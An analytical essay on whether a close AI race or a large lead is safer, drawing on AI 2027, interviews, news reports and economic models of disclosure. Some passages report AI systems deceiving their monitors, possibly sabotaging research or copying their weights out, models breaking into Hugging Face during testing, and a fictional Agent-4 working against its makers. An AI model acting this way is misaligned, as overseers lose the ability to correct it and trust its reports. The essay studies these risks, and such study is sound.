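# Is a close AI race or a large lead safer? Competition, secrecy and safety

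## What do "close race", "large lead" and "secrecy" mean here?

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, use the term "frontier AI company" for only five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. More loosely, a frontier developer is any company that trains systems at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. People who study AI safety disagree about how close these companies should be in capability. Some prefer them nearly level, because a developer with close rivals has to sell its best systems, and the outside world then learns what exists. Others prefer one developer to be well ahead, because it has time to stop and check its work.

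The lead is the distance between the front-runner and its nearest rival, measured in months or in points on some measure of capability. In a close race, the lead is small enough for the rival to overtake soon. A large lead lets the front-runner delay or withhold a system and still stay ahead. How many months count as a large lead depends on how long the front-runner wants to delay. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) imagines a developer that needs six months of work on controlling its system after everything else is ready. A four-month lead would be too short for that developer but more than enough for one that wants three more weeks of testing.

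### How far ahead, and how much disclosed

The words "closed" and "open" are ambiguous in this debate because each can describe either the size of the lead or how much developers disclose. A "closed race" can mean one with a narrow margin or one conducted in secret, and an "open" race can mean one that anybody might win or one in which everybody publishes. To disclose information is to make it available to some audience, and secrecy is withholding it on purpose. Both close races and large leads can occur with or without secrecy.

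| | Much disclosed | Much kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Close race** | Nearly level developers show what their best systems can do, in products or in reports. Outsiders know roughly where the frontier stands, and so do rivals. | Nearly level developers conceal their best systems. Each has to guess how near the others are, and the public may not know how far the technology has come. |
| **Large lead** | One developer is far ahead and tells outsiders what it has. It has time to be careful, and others can check how it spends that time. | One developer is far ahead and keeps its best systems to itself. It has the same time to be careful, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is using it. |

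People usually compare a close race with disclosure (top left of the table) to a large lead with secrecy (bottom right). These differ in both the size of the lead and the level of secrecy, so if the first turns out safer, the reason may be the narrow margin, the disclosure, or both. Comparing the other two boxes as well would help show which.

How close a race is and how much developers keep secret are separate questions, but the answers affect each other. Bostrom expected that if developers promptly released their code and published their algorithms, they would draw level, because only computing power and data would still set them apart. That kind of disclosure would make a race closer, but he didn't think every kind would. He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, each of which comes in degrees. He thought openness about safety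 measures and goals was plausibly good all round, but he worried about openness about code, science and possibly capabilities.

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes a change of mind that leads to a similar conclusion. It defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. Its author used to picture a single scale from secret development to publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). He now prefers an arrangement that doesn't fit on that scale, in which the public knows what the newest systems can do and scientists can study them, but terrorists cannot get the weights. Describing this arrangement requires specifying who learns what.

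### Who learns what

A developer can keep information from rivals, from governments, or from the public and outside scientists, and it can inform one of these groups without informing the others. The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues generally used "internal" to describe systems withheld from the public or from sale, but not necessarily from government agencies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also distinguishes between the government and the public. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the law requires developers to give the state confidential risk summaries, but not the underlying evaluation data, and provides no independent way to verify the summaries.

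Secrecy also sometimes fails against the people a developer most wants to keep out. The AI Futures Project notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, kept its work from Congress but failed to keep it from the Soviet Union. Such secrecy leaves the rival informed and the legislature uninformed, which is nearly the opposite of what a safety argument for secrecy depends on.

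It also matters whether companies disclose information to the public or only to a government. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she would rather see companies publish their most telling data than send it only to an agency. She argued that an office of ten or even fifty people would struggle to interpret the data fast enough and to get others to listen. She would still prefer disclosure to governments over no disclosure.

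Developers can disclose four kinds of information about an AI system. The first is what it can do, which they usually report as scores on standard tests called benchmarks. The second is how they made it, including the algorithms, data and computing power. The third is the evidence that it is safe, such as attempts to get the system past its own monitors, and the fourth is the record of what has gone wrong. Cotra noted that companies do not treat benchmark scores as sensitive. They are more guarded about how fast they find new algorithms, because a fast pace invites imitation and a slow one embarrasses them in front of investors. On failures, she would like to know whether a model in real use inside a company has ever lied about something important and covered up the logs.

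*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that disclosing one kind of information can reveal another. If a company reports that it has shifted much of its computing power to internal use, outsiders learn something about risk, but rivals may also infer that the company is speeding up its research and feel that they must do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets, but notes that this makes independent study harder.

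A developer can easily share one kind of information without the rest. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, produced with the help of an unreleased research version of Anthropic's model Claude. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities behind Lean, software that checks proofs step by step, and its library Mathlib said that they had verified it. That is strong evidence of what the system can do but, as Exame pointed out, no evidence that it is safe for other uses. The proof also contains no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

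News of problems came separately, in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. According to the summary in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, the sources claimed, among other things, that the most advanced internal systems give deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. The summary does not link that claim to the system that produced the proof, and the sources were describing internal discussions, so the claim is much harder to check than the mathematics.

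### Internal deployment and the hidden gap

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The system may write code, generate training data, or design and run experiments for the next system. Charnock and colleagues apply the term to any model that does such privileged work inside a company, even if customers can also buy it. They have a good reason, since a model on public sale can also be rewriting its developer's training code. But this report is concerned with what outsiders cannot see, so it uses internal deployment to mean a developer's use of its own unreleased system for its own work, including AI research.

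The hidden gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal system and its best public one. Outsiders cannot try the internal system, but they may know something about it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it. Outsiders cannot measure how big the gap usually is, but Stix and colleagues collected what evidence they could find. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. The AI Futures Project guesses that the gap is typically three to nine months. Of the 25 researchers in the interview study, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

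A gap can have causes other than secrecy. OpenAI said it had spent those six months with GPT-4 on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model, which is what an advocate of caution would ask for. Cost can also cause a gap. One of the interviewed researchers expected developers to train a large model, find it uneconomical to serve, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, meaning smaller models that learn to imitate its output. He added that keeping the large model back would also stop competitors from distilling it, so a developer could withhold it either to save money or to keep it from competitors.

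The hidden gap also makes comparing public products an unreliable way to measure a lead, so a race that looks close may not be. Suppose developer A's public systems are two months ahead of developer B's. If A's unreleased system is six months ahead of its public one, and B's is only one month ahead, then A's true lead is 2 + 6 − 1 = 7 months. If the two gaps were reversed, A's lead would be 2 + 1 − 6 = −3 months, putting B three months ahead.

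### Danger before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that a system can harm the public before any customer uses it, so testing just before release comes too late to prevent some harms. Most AI companies' safety policies relied on such testing, much as carmakers crash-test cars before sale. That approach suits cars because the main danger is to the people who will ride in them. With an unreleased AI system, however, thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it, or the system may pursue goals that nobody intended. It might, for example, sabotage research or copy its weights to computers outside the company, possibly while it is still being trained. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release, because a company can stop customers from misusing a product by withdrawing it, but the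 weights can still be stolen.

Internal versions may also be riskier than the ones on sale. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and that an internal system can be allowed to do things no customer's chatbot can, such as change experimental code or launch a training run. In 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about what companies permit their internal systems to do.

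By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models had caused real harm by autonomously breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described the break-in as a sign that some of the highest-risk behaviour can appear during the testing meant to precede release. According to Yeni Şafak, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

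Withholding a system from release still removes one large source of danger, malicious customers. METR acknowledges this, and also that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft, because thieves are less likely to target a model they haven't heard of.

### Safer against what?

"Safer" can mean less risk of at least three outcomes. Loss of control or accident is when a system does serious harm that nobody directing it intended. Misuse is when people, such as customers, staff or thieves, deliberately use a system to do harm. Concentration of power is when whoever controls the best systems gains so much economic, political or military strength that nobody else can check them. This last outcome can happen even if the systems work exactly as their makers intend.

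A close race can make one bad outcome more likely and another less likely. In Bostrom's analysis, it may leave the leader unable to pause, or to accept a safe design that runs much more slowly than an unsafe one, which raises the risk of losing control of the AI. It also makes it less likely that a single developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. People who most fear a runaway system can therefore agree with people who most fear an all-powerful company on every fact about a race, and still disagree about how close it should be.

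It is harder to say how competition affects misuse. If it puts strong systems on general sale, more people can abuse them, but more people can also use them for defence. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this defensive use as a reason for spreading AI widely. His argument works only if defence can keep up with attack, and Bostrom, in a separate discussion of worlds with many independent powers, warned that at some level of technology it may not. If an engineered microbe is cheap to make and extremely expensive to guard against, every additional group able to make one adds to the danger, however many well-meaning groups there are.

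One group can gain a large lead, and the concentrated power that comes with it, even when developers share their research. Bostrom reasoned that large organisations have a heavy advantage when each developer has to make every discovery for itself. But when everyone shares what they know and only one idea is still missing, a small group might supply it. If computing power is already plentiful by then, that group could end up with the decisive system, and openness would have made this more likely.

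## Why might a large lead encourage secrecy and a close race prevent it?

Many people who favour a close race do so because they expect it to keep the public informed. Their argument has five steps and needs all of them:

1. A developer far ahead of its rivals can keep its best system to itself without losing customers.
2. It will want to.
3. A developer with close rivals cannot do this, because they would take its customers.
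4. What developers reveal under that pressure is what outsiders need to know.
5. Outsiders who know it will do something that makes AI safer.

### How the leader decides what to sell in *AI 2027*

The best-known illustration is *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose competitors start three to nine months behind. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenBrain can keep its best systems internal and sell products only slightly better than its competitors', because they are too far behind to undercut it with something better.

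OpenBrain numbers its systems from Agent-0 upward, and uses each new one to speed up its own research.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best internal system | What OpenBrain does | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Releases Agent-1 | Several competitors' public systems match or exceed Agent-0 |
| Late 2026 | Agent-1 | Releases Agent-1-mini, ten times cheaper | Competitors seem to be catching up |
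| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Withholds it | It cites the dangers, but mainly wants to use Agent-2 for research |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Withholds it | It plans to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | Releases Agent-3-mini, a weaker and cheaper version | American competitors release systems close to what OpenBrain had in January |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Withholds it | It is using Agent-4 for research, and a Chinese rival is two months behind |

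Cotra's summary slightly simplifies the story, in which OpenBrain waits until competitors have nearly caught up and then releases something much better, rather than staying one small step ahead of the market. In both versions, though, the quality of rivals' products determines when OpenBrain has to sell a better one. Between January and July 2027, the best OpenBrain products the public can buy are Agent-1 and its cheaper version. Over the same months, AI goes from tripling the company's pace of finding better algorithms to multiplying it by ten.

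The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues is a guess about how such a company would behave, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

### The same mechanism in numbers

Suppose a single score measured a system's capability. The leader's best internal system scores 170, and the best rival product scores 150. Customers buy the better product, so the leader sells a system that scores 152 and hides the other 18 points. If the rival's product then improves to 168 while the leader's internal system stays at 170, the leader must sell a system that scores at least 168 to keep its customers, so it can hide at most 2 points.

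The most a leader can hide without falling behind in the market is the difference between its best internal score and the best score among the systems its competitors sell. A rival's unreleased system does not change this limit. If the leader and a rival both have unreleased systems that score 168, but the best system any competitor sells scores 150, the leader can still hide 18 points even though the race is very close.

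The leader also keeps improving its internal system while the rival catches up. If that system has reached 190 by the time the rival sells a system that scores 168, the leader can hide up to 22 points, more than it could at the start. Competition shrinks the hidden gap only when rivals' products improve faster than the leader's internal systems.

### Investors, recruits and staff

A developer in a close race also has to impress investors and researchers. Investors want to see users and revenue, and they will ask why a competitor's published results are better. Skilled researchers can choose where to work, and a famous product helps attract them. A developer with a large lead feels both pressures less. It already looks like the best company to fund or join when it sells a 152 against a rival's 150, so it has no need to show anyone the 170.

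Staff also spread information between companies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's employees go to parties in San Francisco and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the company's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. A close race probably increases this spread, since staff have several comparable employers to move between.

But this kind of leak mostly informs rivals and a small circle of insiders. Cotra said that AI safety workers in the San Francisco area have benefited from their social ties to the companies. She did not think rumours from parties could justify actions that require large sacrifices, or change policy in Washington, London or Brussels the way an official, unrefuted statement could.

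### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Secrecy matters for safety mainly if a company's own staff cannot judge its systems well enough without outside help. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that this is the case in an essay for the AI Futures Project, which he founded.

He expects company leaders who have AGI to keep it quiet for longer than the three to nine months he thinks is typical, because they will fear that the public will turn against them, competitors will race harder, and the government will shut them down. The same delay also hides more progress as research speeds up. In June 2027, OpenBrain finds better algorithms ten times as fast as it would without AI, so a three-month delay hides about 30 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

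Kokotajlo thinks that during the delay, a few dozen people would be responsible for making the system trustworthy and for finding out whether it is. A similarly small group of company leaders and American officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. For example, they might have to decide whether to retrain a system so that people could monitor its reasoning, even if retraining would take time and money and produce a weaker system. He expects the White House to bring in few outside experts, because each one might leak information.

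He worries most about faults that an AI system conceals. Developers can fix many faults once they see them, but a system with the wrong goals might try to stop anyone from noticing or correcting it. If the system is more capable than the people checking it and has wide access, one such fault could be catastrophic. He expects at least a few in any hurried programme. He thinks giving outside scientists access to the system would improve the odds of catching them, and estimates that it would add 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower, though he does not explain how he arrived at those numbers. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel also calls for outside use, proposing that no model should help to build its successor until the public has used it for 90 days. He proposes this partly because he thinks it would help researchers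 improve alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend.

Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would be dangerous even if the system did exactly what its makers wanted, because the same few people would then hold unprecedented power, which they could use to take over the government. He also describes a smaller temptation. Leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI systems how to avoid one.

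He used to hold nearly the opposite view. He thought openness would set off an intense race, won by whoever cut corners on safety or used AI most aggressively to seize power. He now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies have even if the American public does not. He also used to think the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to build it first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse it. He says he is not confident in these conclusions.

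He has some support for the claim about China. According to Rodriguez, in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a 2025 interview, security staff at AI companies had told him that the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated the companies and could take what it really wanted. Companies forgo stronger security because it would slow them down against competitors, according to the interview's summary. If that is right, a close race does make secrets leak, but to foreign intelligence services. But the evidence is second-hand, and a good security team would assume that spies had got in whether or not they had.

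In his essay, Kokotajlo argues against secrecy. He wants countries to coordinate so that everyone can slow down, and companies to report what their internal systems can do. A company with a large lead could also report this, so his argument favours a close race only if competition is the most reliable way to get the information out.

### Does a lead give a company a reason to hide?

A lead makes it easier for a company to hide its best product, but doesn't explain why it would want to. In most markets, a firm with a much better product sells it and charges more. The leader in the numerical example would sell its 170 if customers paid enough extra for it.

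Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, applies this reasoning to AI and reaches nearly the reverse of Cotra's account. AI companies earn much of their money by selling other firms access to their models for use in software, charging by the amount used. The newsletter argues that if one or two developers had a long lead, they would do best to sell this access at a high markup. If several were level, the price of access would fall, and they would do better to sell finished products built on the models. A developer with a narrow lead, as the newsletter judged OpenAI and Anthropic to have, might do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that its competitors could not, while the lead lasted.

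There are good commercial reasons to doubt that companies would go this far. Big Technology itself notes that hoarding would probably destroy the income from selling access to models, a serious loss for companies preparing to go public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had disavowed hoarding that week. Secrecy would also be incomplete, because a company that suddenly sold excellent accounting, medical and design software would reveal that it had something unusual, though not what else the hidden model could do.

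The newsletter Big Technology and the scenario *AI 2027* disagree partly because the newsletter has a company using its best system to make products, while the scenario has OpenBrain using it to make better AI. Using the system for research gives a company a reason to withhold it from customers at any size of lead, because a chip can't run it for a customer and for research at the same time. Suppose an hour of the system's work would earn $100 from a customer, but would bring the next model forward by enough to be worth $300 to the company. The company will keep that hour for itself whether its lead is two weeks or two years. A close rival raises both figures, because losing a customer costs the company more and each day of research becomes more urgent. Which figure rises more depends on how much the system speeds up research, so a close race could reduce sales of the best system as easily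 as increase them.

A company that sells a system good at AI research is also selling research help to its competitors. A follower could use the system to build the next generation without having paid to develop the earlier ones. The leader might forbid this in its terms of sale, but it might be unable to enforce the ban. A leader has the most to lose from this when a follower is close behind, which is another reason a narrow lead might discourage a company from selling its system.

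People who argue that a large lead encourages secrecy can accept all of this. They need only claim that companies may want secrecy whether or not they are far ahead, for the reasons Kokotajlo gives or to save computing power, and that a company far ahead is freer to act on that wish. This claim is weaker than the first two steps of the argument as people usually put it, and more believable.

### When close rivals both hold back

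The third step, that close rivals cannot hide their best systems, depends on at least one of them being willing to sell. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases models after its competitors release public products. By September 2027 DeepCent, the fictional Chinese developer, is only two months behind OpenBrain, but it is using its systems to speed up its own research. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 secret despite its small lead.

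Something similar may have happened in reality. In November 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had put on sale. Her sources said the companies had struggled to make the models safe enough to release. She also reported that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If two leading companies hold back for the same reason, neither takes customers from the other, so both face less pressure to release.

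In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimated that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. He used a chart by METR of the dates on which most of the company's staff could use each model. This is one person's reading of a chart, but it is enough to rule out the simplest version of the argument, in which a close race eliminates the gap between internal and public models. The gap might still have been larger if Anthropic had been further ahead of its competitors.

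The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will sell what it has, which limits how much the others can hide. Big Technology expected as many as five, six or seven developers at the frontier, including Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. If a developer six months behind sells everything it has, the two leading companies can hide only about six months' progress, even if they are level with each other and both keep their progress secret.

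Competition for customers need not lead to a public release, because companies can also sell a strong system only to selected customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), by June 2026 Anthropic had opened its strongest cybersecurity model to more than 200 companies and governments, and OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Such a company earns money and stays competitive while most people, including most scientists, cannot test the system. This is far from complete secrecy, because hundreds of organisations know first-hand what the model does.

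### Could a company keep the secret?

The most important thing for a company to hide would be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI systems at an increasing rate. People disagree about how much of it outsiders would notice.

Sceptics point out that nobody can hide a data centre the size of a small town, that investors will not keep putting billions into a product they cannot see, and that hundreds of employees would know. They also expect AI to keep improving gradually, with several cheap systems close behind the best one, so no company would have much to hide.

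Others reply that a data centre full of AIs doing research looks the same from outside as one that serves a popular chatbot, and that a company would already have built most of it. The company could keep selling weaker systems to pay its bills. It would need fewer human staff, and it could monitor everything its AI workers wrote and erase their memories. An employee who spoke out might sound like one more person exaggerating about AI, unless they had logs or internal documents as proof. Steady progress inside a company can also look sudden from outside. If a company releases a system every six months and its research becomes three times as fast, each release will contain as much progress as 18 months of research used to produce.

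These replies make it believable that a project could stay secret for a few months, and those months could be all that mattered if research were moving fast enough. Most of the replies apply equally to close races and large leads. The exception is the reply that a company can fund itself by selling weaker systems. That works only while those systems are still the best on the market, or nearly so, and a close rival that sells its best work takes that income away. A government that wanted the project badly enough could replace the lost income, but some officials would then have to know about the project.

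### What outsiders learn, and what they do with it

Outsiders can test a system for faults once it is on sale, but they do not learn how it behaved inside the company or how much it sped up research there. Cotra thinks the speed-up matters most. She does not expect benchmark scores alone to make anyone raise the alarm, because scores on each test rise and level off near the maximum, and then a harder test replaces it. Even perfect scores on the tests of the time would not have convinced her that a system could take over the world. She said that a company making discoveries faster than before would be a late but very clear sign of danger. Companies closely guard information about how much AI speeds up their research, and competition gives them more reason to do so.

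In *AI 2027*, anyone can use Agent-3-mini from July 2027, but the public doesn't learn about the more advanced Agent-4 until October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo showing that OpenBrain has built it and that the company's own researchers think it may be working against them. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute doesn't see the systems kept inside the company. A public release does show the minimum that developers can do. If the race is close and developers are willing to sell their models, the true frontier cannot be far above that minimum, and outsiders who know this can make a fair guess at what unreleased systems can do.

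People may not act on a guess, or even on good information. After the release of Agent-3-mini, enthusiasts celebrate, sceptics list what it still cannot do, and nobody agrees on what is happening. Cotra prefers public evidence to private warnings partly because it could settle such disputes. She would like sceptical experts, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, to be able to look at the data and say publicly that they had changed their minds. She hopes society would then redirect AI labour from building stronger AI to protecting against it. She added that the leading company would have no selfish reason to do this alone, because a company behind it could catch up. A warning of 6 to 18 months might give everyone time to agree to do it together.

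After the October leak in *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain jointly with its managers. Researchers worried about Agent-4 ask the committee to stop all use of it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would give up America's lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it carries on.

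## What does competition bring into the open, and what does it keep hidden?

In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 because somebody leaks a memo. Economists have studied when firms disclose information voluntarily. The best-known answer is "unravelling", which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described in separate 1981 papers. A firm with good news reveals it, which makes the silent firms look worse, until even a firm with mediocre news would rather publish than be mistaken for the worst.

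### How silence gives a firm away

Suppose an independent laboratory has tested three AI developers' systems for safety and given them scores of 90, 60 and 30. Buyers know the three scores, but not which developer got which. Each developer can either publish its true score or stay silent. Buyers pay more for a safer system, and they assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones.

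If all three developers keep their scores private, buyers treat each as if it had scored 60, the average. The developer that scored 90 does better by publishing, so it publishes. The two that are still silent scored 60 and 30, so buyers now treat each as if it had scored 45, and the developer that scored 60 publishes too. Buyers then know that the remaining developer scored 30.

*Deterrent Disclosure* (Glaeser and Landsman, 2019) recounts early models in which managers reveal what they know because investors would otherwise assume the worst. The same pressure leads AI developers to publish safety scores only if buyers can check the scores, know that every developer has one, can work out what silence means, and care enough about safety to pay for it. Publishing must also cost the developer almost nothing.

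Unravelling does not require a close race. Suppose a single developer has no rivals, and buyers think it might have scored 90, 60 or 30. It would publish a 90, so if it published nothing, buyers would guess 45, the average of 60 and 30. It would therefore publish a 60 too, and buyers would take silence to mean 30. A close race may add to the pressure to publish, because doubtful buyers can go to a rival, but unravelling alone is not an argument for a close race.

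Buyers also pay mainly for evidence about risks to themselves. A bank that uses an AI system to answer its customers wants to know how often the answers are wrong. It has much less reason to pay for evidence about whether the developer's unreleased systems might sabotage the developer's own research, even if the public has a great deal at stake.

### When a firm can keep quiet

Unravelling fails if buyers cannot check what firms claim. If developers could publish any score they liked, all three would claim 90. Buyers would learn nothing and would still treat each developer as if it had scored 60. Outsiders often cannot check claims about how an AI system behaves inside a company, because they cannot repeat the tests.

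It also fails if disclosure is costly. Robert Verrecchia observed in 1983 that firms rarely disclose everything, and showed that a cost of disclosure could explain why. For example, competitors may learn something useful. Suppose publishing a safety score hurts a developer as much as losing 20 points would. The developer with 90 still publishes, since 90 − 20 = 70 is better than the 60 it would get by staying silent. But the developer with 60 would end up with 40 by publishing, and gets 45 by staying silent alongside the developer with 30. If publishing hurt as much as losing 50 points, nobody would publish. As Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025) note in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, anyone faced with a silent firm then has to guess whether its news was bad or just too costly to reveal.

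A developer that discloses little is more likely to lose buyers when it has close rivals, but those rivals are also the firms best able to use whatever it reveals. Theorists who built on Verrecchia's work mostly concluded that competition discourages disclosure. A forecast of high earnings, for instance, might encourage competitors to produce more. According to Glaeser and Landsman, most of the data either linked competition to less disclosure or showed no relation.

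Finally, a firm can hide bad evidence if buyers do not know that the evidence exists. Masako Darrough's 1993 model allows for firms that have nothing to disclose. If the example also includes three developers that have never taken the safety test, and buyers expect their systems to average 60, the tested developers with scores of 90 and 60 publish. Buyers cannot tell the silent developer that scored 30 from the three untested ones. They treat each of the four as (60 + 60 + 60 + 30) ÷ 4 = 52.5, so the developer with 30 gains 22.5 points by keeping quiet. If developers had to say which tests they had run, even without giving the results, buyers could again identify that developer.

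### Competing for customers and competing for ideas

Inventions are a better comparison for AI than earnings forecasts. Glaeser and Landsman studied 206,636 successful applications for American patents by publicly traded firms. A patent lets an inventor temporarily stop others from using an invention, in return for a public description of how to recreate it. The patent office publishes an application 18 months after filing if the firm also wants protection abroad. Otherwise, it publishes the application when it decides the case, which took an average of 34 months in this sample. Firms can ask for earlier publication, so the date shows how willing they are to disclose.

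Firms in more competitive industries published earlier. In industries one standard deviation more concentrated than average, meaning dominated by fewer firms, publication came a little over three months later. To test whether competition was the cause, Glaeser and Landsman looked at changes in import tariffs, which weaken foreign competition. Firms published later after tariffs rose and earlier, by about the same amount, after tariffs fell. They had not changed their behaviour beforehand. This is fairly strong evidence that competition causes firms to publish earlier.

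A firm might publish early to attract licence fees or to deter competitors. If it were selling licences, competitors' products should have become more like its own. They became less like the firm's products after early publication, which suggests that competitors were moving away.

But this was competition for customers. Glaeser and Landsman separately measured competition to make the same discoveries. Apple and Intel, for example, patent similar technology but do not sell competing products, while Apple and Nokia both sold smartphones. Firms facing more competition for discoveries published their patents *later*. This result is less secure because the tariff test does not cover it. It makes sense, though, since a competitor in research can build on a published invention or find a way around the patent.

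The leading AI companies compete for customers and in research at the same time. The study therefore suggests that a close AI race would have opposite effects, because competition for customers would encourage disclosure and competition in research would discourage it. It leaves open which effect would be stronger. AI developers also often lack the protection that lets a patent holder publish safely. Competition can also have opposite effects on different disclosures by the same kind of firm. Glaeser and Landsman cite an earlier study, also based on tariffs, in which competition led firms to make fewer voluntary earnings forecasts.

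### Announcing that something works

A firm can announce an invention without explaining how it works, just as an AI company can publish a benchmark score without revealing its training method. Angenendt and Ganglmair modelled a leader that has applied for a patent and must decide whether to tell a follower.

When the leader announces a success, its patent discourages the follower by making a similar invention riskier to use, but the success also shows that such an invention is possible. Suppose the follower is considering a project that costs $40 million, would bring in $100 million if it worked, and has a 30% chance of working. The expected income is $30 million, so the follower does not start. If the leader then announces success with a very similar approach, the follower might raise its estimate to 60%. The expected income becomes $60 million, and the follower starts. In the model, a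 leader whose research closely resembles the follower's may therefore keep quiet even when an announcement would otherwise help it in the market.

The announcement helps the leader in the market if competitors respond to a stronger rival by producing less, as they do in some industries. In other industries they respond by cutting prices, so the leader gains by hiding its strength.

Angenendt and Ganglmair compared these predictions with 1,797 press releases from 2015 to 2021 in which firms announced pending patents in the United States. At least one announcement appeared in 35% of the industries where competitors tend to retreat, and in 30% of those where they tend to fight back. Announcements were also less common in industries where firms sold similar products, which the researchers used as a sign that the firms' research was similar.

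These are correlations between industries, and the one about similar products is hard to reconcile with Glaeser and Landsman's main finding, since firms with similar products usually compete for the same customers. The studies measured different things (press releases in one, the timing of full technical descriptions in the other), and only Glaeser and Landsman had something close to a natural experiment. Still, the mechanism is plausible for AI. Companies in a close race are probably working on similar ideas, and news that one of those ideas works could be very useful to a rival that was about to give up on it.

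### Giving technology away to slow a rival

Bostrom expected that prompt disclosure of code and algorithms would close the gaps between AI developers. In the model in *Some like it free* (Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky, 2012), disclosure can instead slow a follower down, because it gives the follower a reason to stop its own research and wait for something to copy.

Suppose the follower could develop a technology itself in 12 months for $100 million, or copy the leader's published version in 18 months for $20 million. If each month of delay costs it $10 million in lost sales, copying loses it $60 million in sales but saves $80 million in development. The follower therefore copies, and the leader gets six more months without competition. Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky conclude that a follower may even want to limit how much it can copy for free.

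The follower will not wait if delay is too expensive. Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky's slides on the model cite an estimate that HP, the computer maker, lost $1.1 million in revenue for each day that one new machine was late. In the example, if a month of delay cost $20 million rather than $10 million, the follower would lose $120 million by waiting, so it would do its own research. An AI developer would lose even more from delay if it expected its next system to speed up later research. This reason for openness is therefore probably weakest when AI speeds up AI research, which is the kind of race that worries people most.

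### The largest inventions

Even where competition encourages disclosure, it may not bring out the most important discoveries. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, modelled an inventor who has found a cheaper way to make a product and has one competitor. The inventor chooses whether to patent the process and how much of it to reveal. Revealing more shows the competitor how low the inventor's costs are, which may persuade it to produce less, but also gives it more to copy. If the process is patented, the competitor can copy what it has learned but may have to pay damages.

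Say the old process costs $10 a unit, and the expected damages for copying the new one are 10% of the selling price. In the model, a competitor that copies a process costing *s* behaves as if its cost were *s* ÷ (1 − 0.1). If the new process costs $9.50, copying it is like having a cost of $10.56. The competitor is better off with the old process, so the inventor can safely patent the new one and reveal all of it. If the new process costs $2, copying is like having a cost of $2.22, and the competitor will copy it if it can.

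Anton and Yao found that inventors patent small inventions and disclose them fully. Inventors also patent larger ones but keep part of them secret. A competitor then copies the disclosed part, and the damages it expects to pay for infringement work like a licence fee. When legal protection is weak, inventors do not patent the largest inventions and rely heavily on secrecy instead. Protection is often weak in practice. Anton and Yao cite a study of 48 innovations in which competitors had imitated 60% of the patented, successful ones within four years.

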